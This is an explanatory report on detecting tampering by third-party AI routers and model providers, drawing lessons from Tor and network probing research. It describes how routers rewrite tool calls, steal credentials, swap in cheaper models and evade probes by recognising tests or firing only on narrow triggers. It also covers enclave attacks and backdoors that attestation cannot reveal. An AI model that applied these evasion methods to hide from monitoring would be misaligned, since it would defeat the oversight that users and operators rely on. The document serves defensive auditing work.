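The user's software needs to have, in advance, the provider's public key and a record that the provider signs its replies. Otherwise a router's operator could remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't offer one. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching the key directly from the provider or including it with the software. Neither method works if the router's operator also supplies the software.

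Neither trial involved a major provider signing its own replies. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that providers attached no verifiable signatures, and Guan lists a public verification library and shared test cases as remaining work. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues still discussed signing as a research proposal that needs a provider's support. It seems unlikely that any major provider had adopted either scheme by then, though none of these works surveyed providers systematically.

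### What a signature leaves open

A router can copy every password and conversation that passes through it and forward the signed reply unchanged. Sign-c's optional encryption would prevent this by hiding the content from the router, but the provider has to support that as well.

A signature also shows only who sent a reply. It stays valid if a provider quietly serves a cheaper model or an intruder controls the provider's inference server. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights a provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt. Software signatures have the same limit. The second malicious LiteLLM release, in October 2026, had a genuine signature because the attackers controlled the project's release process.

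### What trusted hardware proves about a router

Trusted hardware can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the program inside it and signs a statement containing the hash. Before sending anything, a user's software can check that this hash matches the one it expects.

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS on this principle. Only the 851 lines of code that carry requests and replies run in the enclave, and the user's encrypted connection ends there. Accounts, scheduling and billing run outside it. The list of providers the enclave may contact is part of the measured program, so the operator can't redirect a request to a different company.

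In tests, AEGIS blocked attacks that altered commands, replaced packages, activated only on a trigger or copied secrets. A signature alone can't stop secrets from being copied. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 3.7 of which came from relaying the request at all. It added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request. Opening a session added another 12 milliseconds.

The attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A router that steals passwords would also get a valid attestation of its code. Someone therefore has to read the code, build it independently and confirm that the hash matches the attested one. AEGIS also records each release in a public log, so that an operator can't show one version to auditors and another to a user. To test how easy the code is to review, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it. One coding agent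 found eight and another found all ten. This is encouraging for such a small program, but faults hidden by an attacker can be harder to find than those planted for a test.

The router's operator can still see the size and timing of each piece of a reply. Xie and colleagues warn that this can reveal token lengths, which earlier research used to reconstruct parts of the text. The operator is better placed to do this than a stranger on the network, because every connection passes through the router. Padding each piece would hide the sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

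### Attested models and attacks on enclaves

A provider can run the model itself inside trusted hardware. According to Xie and colleagues, some services already let users verify the serving software before sending a prompt, but only for models those services host.

Attestation lets a user verify only what the hardware measured. If the hash covers the serving program but not the weights, the operator could load a different model without changing the hash. If it covers the weights too, the user knows which file the server loaded, but not whether that file was sound, because a backdoor planted during training would be part of the attested model. A measurement taken at start-up would also miss later changes, such as new instructions the operator supplies while the model is running.

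The hardware can fail too, and Xie and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. In some, a hostile operating system works out secrets by watching how the enclave uses memory. Others, such as the 2018 attack Foreshadow, exploit the way a processor runs instructions ahead of time and can extract protected data and keys. Someone who obtains the keys that sign attestations could forge an attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. Researchers have also attacked protected virtual machines, a newer design. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis, so AEGIS offers protection only if its hardware is secure.

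### Where probes remain useful

Most customers in late 2026 can't choose these safeguards over probes, because they can't add a provider's signature or an enclave to somebody else's service. They can run probes, since Wu and colleagues needed only ordinary accounts to test 20 routers.

Where these safeguards exist, they would replace much of the testing for dishonest routers. A customer with signed replies wouldn't need hundreds of probes to look for a rare edit to a tool call, because the software would check every call, whatever triggers the edit. The safeguards help less with changes on the provider's own servers. For a closed model, customers can't replay requests, and a valid signature doesn't reveal a change of weights. They can still send the same short prompts every day and compare the replies with earlier ones.

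Probes can also find errors that a replay repeats. If the provider and the checker run the same faulty software, their results may agree exactly, but a question with a known answer would expose the fault. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that answers every request with zeros, which would be perfectly deterministic.

Canary credentials remain useful on any route without end-to-end encryption. Even an attested router passes plain text to the provider and back to the agent, which may send it on to tool endpoints. Those endpoints need their own tests, because a signature can show that a request to send an email came from the model, but not that the email tool sent it only to the right person.

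Finally, a customer can test the safeguard by removing a signature, changing one letter of a signed command or presenting the attestation of an unapproved program. The software should refuse each time. Xie and colleagues ran tests of this kind on AEGIS. Their tests included a case where a release was missing from the public log and one where someone had rolled the log back to an earlier state, and the software rejected both.

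## How probing an AI deployment differs from probing a computer network

Researchers were testing computer networks for tampering long before companies sold access to language models. Internet traffic passes through machines that neither the sender nor the recipient controls, and anyone who takes over one of them can read, change or discard what it carries. Two of the network tests resemble tests of AI services. Decoy logins transfer almost unchanged, but hidden probes transfer less well because a model has to read a request to answer it.

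### Active and passive measurement of networks

Data travels over the internet in small blocks called packets, which network routers pass towards their destination. (An AI router, by contrast, forwards whole requests for a model.) The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the usual definitions for measuring packet traffic in RFC 7799, *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)* (Morton, 2016). Under these definitions, a method is active if it generates packets for measurement. A passive method relies solely on packets that would be there anyway, and must not add, remove or change any. A draft replacement, *Active, Passive, and Hybrid Metrics and Methods* (Fioccola, 2026), leaves these definitions unchanged.

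The same distinction separates probing an AI service from studying its logs. Some methods fall between the two, and Morton calls them hybrid. One kind marks ordinary packets to make them easier to measure. Another combines ordinary traffic with traffic generated for the test. By these definitions, LINEUP is hybrid, and so is replay with an agreed seed, because the seed marks an ordinary request for later checking.

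Morton wrote the definitions for measuring performance, such as delay and lost packets. Active tests and passive observation can both give wrong results even when nobody is cheating. An active test of a connection's capacity adds traffic, which may slow everyone down, including the test. A passive estimate can be too low because the computers sending data at the time may be slower than the connection.

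Passive methods often need two observation points. To measure delay, for example, an engineer records a packet as it enters the network and again as it leaves, and each record must contain enough information to match the two. Matching the agent's log against Postmark's in the same way would have exposed postmark-mcp.

### Stealth probing: hiding tests among encrypted traffic

Machines that treat tests specially are an old problem in networking. *Stealth Probing* (Avramopoulos and Rexford, 2006) considers an attacker who takes over a network router and sets it to discard certain data packets while letting test packets through. The usual test, ping, sends a short request and waits for an echo. The attacker can recognise the ping and deliver it, so the path would appear to work.

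The recipient could instead report how many data packets arrived, and sign the report so the attacker can't forge it. But a correct total doesn't show whether packets arrived late, and it is too coarse to expose an attack on one address among many.

Avramopoulos and Rexford's solution is to send both data and probes through an encrypted tunnel between two trusted routers, one at each end of the path. A machine in the middle can't distinguish data from probes, so it can't discard data without also discarding probes. The sender pads each probe to the size of a typical data packet and varies the time between probes, since size and timing would otherwise reveal which packets are probes.

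A second version needs no extra probe packets. The sender and receiver agree on a hash function and apply it to the unencrypted contents of every packet. If the result falls below an agreed limit, the packet counts as a probe and the receiver must acknowledge it. If this rule selects one packet in 1,000 and the path carries 100,000 packets a second, the sender gets 100 probes a second from ordinary traffic. By the formula for missed triggers, an attacker who discards 1% of packets would have a 95% chance of discarding at least one probe within three seconds. Networks also lose some packets when there is no attack, so the sender would need more than those 300 probes to distinguish an attack from ordinary loss.

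The 2006 paper proposes the design but doesn't measure how well it works. In *Secure Availability Monitoring Using Stealth Probes*, Avramopoulos, Syrivelis and colleagues later implemented and evaluated the version that uses data packets as probes.

A single failed path does not show which machine is at fault, so the 2006 paper also describes how to combine results from several places. Suppose the path through routers A, B and D loses packets, and so does the path through C, B and E. A fault at B alone would explain both failures, while any explanation without B needs at least two faulty routers. The operator therefore investigates B first. An attacker can make the fault harder to locate by disrupting only a few paths, but then does less damage.

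### Decoy logins and content checks on Tor

The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by sending traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, usually three. The last one, the exit relay, removes Tor's final layer of encryption and forwards the traffic to its destination. If the connection has no other encryption, the exit relay's operator can read and change all the traffic, as the operator of an AI router can.

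In *Detecting Traffic Snooping in Tor Using Decoys* (2011), Chakravarty, Portokalidis and colleagues looked for exit relays that stole passwords. They set up their own mail servers and created a separate username and password for each combination of exit relay and server. Every day, their software logged in through each relay that allowed it, 661 for reading mail and 522 for sending it. A login the researchers had not made themselves meant someone had stolen the password on that route.

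In ten months the researchers recorded ten such incidents. The thief first logged in between 2 and 21 hours after they had last sent the password. In April 2011, after thefts through two relays in India, the researchers changed the passwords, and the attacker had the new ones within a day. The paper counts ten exit relays, but it reports the same relay in both the seventh and tenth incidents, which would make nine. In an extended study, Chakravarty, Polychronakis and colleagues reported 18 cases involving 14 exit relays over 30 months.

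Winter, Köwer and colleagues, in *Spoiled Onions* (2014), used decoy logins and checks for altered content to test Tor's exit relays, which then numbered roughly 1,000. For the content checks, a program connected to known destinations through each relay and compared the responses with the expected ones. These checks exposed 40 relays over seven months, and the decoy logins exposed 27 over about four months. Two relays appear in both groups, so the total is 65.

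That total overstates the number of attackers. Of the 40 relays with altered content, four were affected by censorship of website addresses, four used a filtering service that blocked certain sites, and two ran antivirus software that opened encrypted mail connections. Excluding these ten leaves 55 relays. Another 20 of the 40 probably belonged to one person or group, because they used forged certificates with a common origin or shared other unusual features. A certificate is the file that proves a website's identity to a browser, and a forged one can let an attacker read encrypted traffic.

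Most of the relays that stole passwords did not fail a content check, so passing one test was weak evidence that a relay would pass the other. Likewise, comparing model replies can't rule out that an AI router is stealing keys.

### Encryption cannot hide a probe from the model

A network router can forward a packet without being able to read its contents because it needs only the address, but an inference server needs the prompt itself. Most AI routers can currently read a probe too. Encryption could hide the probe from the router if the provider supported it, but the program that runs the model would still receive the probe in plain text.

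Stealth probing also assumes that both ends of the path are honest and that only the middle is suspect. With an AI service, the tester often suspects the provider at the far end, and a provider that has replaced its own model will not help expose the replacement.

Without encryption, the tester has to make probes look like normal use. The Tor researchers faced this problem too, because exit relays can read unencrypted traffic. Winter and colleagues changed the status messages of their decoy file server to match those of a common program, and filled their decoy mailboxes with up to 6,000 dummy emails. Their scanner never connected directly to an exit relay, since a connection from outside Tor would have revealed the test.

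However, the Tor scanner had an advantage that a tester of models lacks. An attacker might suspect a visitor who fetches a website's certificate and leaves without opening a page, but by then the scanner already has the forged certificate it needs as evidence. An inference server, by contrast, receives the whole probe before it produces the first token of the reply, so the operator can recognise the probe in time to send it to the genuine model.

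Probes for AI services therefore need to resemble real requests in their content, as CertClaim's did when its tasks came from the same software projects as ordinary requests. Replaying logged requests, like the second version of stealth probing, uses ordinary traffic as the test, so the operator has nothing unusual to recognise. But replaying a model's reply requires the model's weights, whereas the far end of an encrypted tunnel needs only a shared key.

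### A packet has one correct form, while a reply has many

The Tor scanner stored the correct certificate's fingerprint and raised an alert if it received any other. One mismatch justified a closer look. But a genuine model's replies vary even at temperature zero, so a single unexpected reply is weak evidence of tampering, and the test has to be statistical.

This contrast has exceptions. Networks lose and delay packets even without tampering, so tests for those problems are statistical too. Even exact network checks can mislead when a large website uses different addresses or certificates in different regions. Some checks of AI services are exact, such as comparing the package name in a reply with the one requested. If an exact check is possible for the suspected tampering, it is worth trying before a statistical one.

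### The reference may change or depend on the conversation

In many of the Tor tests, the researchers controlled the destination, so they knew exactly what the exit relay should return. A tester who owns the database behind a tool endpoint likewise knows what the endpoint should return. Someone with a trusted copy of an open-weight model can also predict the correct output, but less exactly, because outputs vary even between servers that haven't been tampered with.

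For a closed model, the reference is another commercial service, whose operator can change it without notice. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the official service's score on the Claude Opus 5 questions ranged from 96.8% to 100% across collections. A router that has changed nothing could match the official service one week and differ from it the next. Faults at the official service, such as Anthropic's in August 2025, can cause the same mismatch.

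A model's reply also depends on the conversation so far, so the reference reply needs the same history as the suspect one. Engineers testing a network path seldom have to consider this, because a router normally forwards a packet the same way whatever the earlier packets contained. They can open a new connection and learn something about the existing ones.

Networks aren't entirely free of such effects. Morton notes that a network may respond to heavy test traffic by rerouting some of it, and that the effect can outlast the test. Someone testing a chat model can avoid disturbing the original conversation by sending probes to a copy of it, as Tian did. Using a copy doesn't help if a tool has already sent an email or changed a record.

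### Probes cost more and can set off actions

In under 50 seconds, Winter and colleagues could scan at least 98% of the Tor exit relays that responded, and they made about 54,000 decoy connections in four months. Testing AI services at that scale is expensive. One KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs only about $0.67, but auditing 1,000 routers once a day at that price would cost about $245,000 a year. Tracking log probabilities is far cheaper, but it detects only changes.

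The main side effect of a network probe is extra traffic. Probing an AI agent can have larger side effects because the agent may act on the reply. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that replies to coding agents can contain file edits, shell commands and changes to a program's dependencies, so an altered reply can change a software project as well as the text a developer reads. A tester who executes the commands therefore needs a sandbox.

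### Finding the routers and acting on the results

Tor's central servers publish a signed, updated list of all its relays every hour, so the researchers could test nearly every exit relay that was online. Nobody keeps such a list of AI routers. Wu and colleagues found theirs through web searches, community lists and recommendations from four chatbots, so their sample can't show how common tampering is across the market.

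The Tor Project can also act on a finding. When someone reports a bad exit relay, it first tries to reproduce the attack. If it can, the operators of the central servers mark the relay as bad, and within about a day users' software stops choosing it as an exit. The relay can still serve elsewhere in the chain, where it can't read the traffic.

Wu and colleagues kept the names of their 20 routers private, so customers can't use the results to avoid the bad ones. Several websites publish rankings of AI routers, but Wu and colleagues found that the sites' public descriptions lack the validation data and false-positive rates needed to treat a score as proof of which model a router is using. Statistical evidence also makes a public blacklist harder to run fairly, because a router that fails one test may pass a second for many reasons. The Tor Project, by contrast, can fetch a forged certificate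 again and show it to anyone.

### Which methods carry over

Decoy credentials work for both kinds of system, because they detect a thief's later use of them and don't depend on how the intermediary handles the traffic. Thieves used 128 (0.24%) of the credentials that Winter and colleagues sent over Tor. Half of the login attempts came within 48 hours, but one came after 63 days. A tester of AI routers who stops checking after a week could therefore miss some thefts.

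As with AI routers, the number of thieves caught is a minimum. *Honey Onions*, a later study of Tor relays that hold directory information for hidden services, likewise reports a lower bound of 110 snooping relays in 72 days.

Identifying the thief is also difficult in both settings. Chakravarty and colleagues gave each exit relay its own passwords, but someone between the relay and the mail server could still have stolen them. They considered this unlikely, partly because some of the later logins came from the relay itself. They planned to place decoy servers in several networks, so that if passwords for all of the servers were stolen, the theft would point to the relay they shared. A tester could adapt this to AI routers by sending different credentials through one router to models from different providers. If thieves used all the credentials, the router or one of its suppliers would be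 a more likely source of the leak than any single provider.

Repeated measurement matters just as much. Some of the Tor relays with forged certificates attacked only a fraction of connections, which the researchers estimated at 12% to 86%. At 12%, a single test connection misses the attack 88% of the time, and it takes 24 connections to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Morton warns that evenly spaced tests can give biased results for traffic that is not evenly spaced, which is another reason to vary the timing of probes.

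Attacking selectively also reduces what the attacker gains. When a user accepted the forged certificate despite the browser's warning, the browser fetched it again, and the relay treated this as a new connection. The attack succeeded only if the relay attacked both connections, so a relay that attacked half of all connections would succeed against only a quarter of the users willing to accept the certificate. Similarly, an AI router saves less money if it sends fewer requests to a cheaper model.

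But repeated tests can still miss an attacker who chooses targets. In an earlier version of the Tor study, also called *Spoiled Onions*, Winter and Lindskog (2014) report that the same group of relays began attacking connections to Facebook while leaving other popular sites alone. They argue that an attacker can always narrow an attack further, while a scanner can't keep adding destinations. The triggers in AI routers, such as a project being written in Rust, give the attacker the same advantage.

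They responded by checking the connections that users actually make. They modified the Tor browser to fetch any suspicious certificate again through a different exit relay and compare the two copies. LINEUP applies the same idea to a conversation with a model, using the official service as the second route. The browser's check costs almost nothing and runs only after a warning, whereas LINEUP needs several paid replies per turn and has no warning to trigger it.

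Testing from several vantage points also works for AI deployments, with one limitation. A second account, location or official platform can reveal that a problem affects only some users. But to locate the fault by comparing paths, as in the example with network routers A to E, a tester must know which machines each path includes, and buyers of AI services usually don't. Two AI routers with different names may buy access from the same supplier, and a tester who treats them as independent could blame both for a fault further along the chain.

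### The cases side by side

The table includes experiments and faults as well as attacks. Where it lists what a test could have shown, nobody is known to have run that test at the time.

| Case | What changed | Passive observation | Active tests | What neither could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tor exit relays, 2013–14 (Winter and colleagues) | Certificates and web pages; some relays stole passwords | Forged certificates caused browser warnings; password theft left no visible sign | Exposed 65 relays, about ten of them only misconfigured or censored | Whether the thief was always at the relay |
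| AI routers that rewrote commands (Liu and colleagues) | Tool calls | On generated examples, screening caught half of replaced package names, with many false flags | Exposed 9 of 428 routers | Whether other routers attack under untested conditions |
| AI routers that leaked keys (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing in the replies | Nothing | Canary credentials exposed 17 routers | Who on the route took the keys; thefts without later use |
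| Twenty commercial routers (Wu and colleagues) | Answers and token counts | Charges matched the reported tokens at all six routers checked | Nine routers differed in accuracy in the first round; five reported large token surpluses | Which model answered; whether the extra tokens existed |
| Switch to a cheaper model at turn five (Tian's experiment) | Later replies | A classifier caught 45% to 94% of substitutes from one reply | Probes caught all substitutes but also flagged many honest conversations | How often real routers do this |
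| Monitoring of 189 endpoints (Chauvin and colleagues) | Usually unknown | Not tested | 37 suspected changes | The causes; any tampering from before monitoring began |
| Bit flips in GPU memory (laboratory tests) | Weights in memory | A checksum of the stored file still matches | A fixed input inside the server caught 91% to 99.8% of random flips | Whether a customer's probes could detect them |
| Faults at Anthropic, 2025 | Request routing and token selection | User complaints led to the investigation | Existing evaluations missed the faults | To customers, whether the decline was deliberate |
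| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users noticed irrelevant replies within hours | Hourly questions could have exposed it slightly sooner | Who made the change |
| Malicious LiteLLM release, March 2026 | Software package that stole keys | A frozen laptop led to the discovery | Probes of replies would have shown nothing; a canary credential could have revealed theft | How many downloads led to stolen keys |
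| postmark-mcp, 2025 | A hidden copy of each email | Postmark's log could show the extra recipient; the agent's log could not | A sandbox with a fake email service could have exposed it | How many emails the developer received |
| Signature-based backdoor (mathematical proof) | Output for secretly signed inputs | A log might contain a signed input, with nothing to mark it as one | No practical number of queries can find it | Whether an unused backdoor exists |
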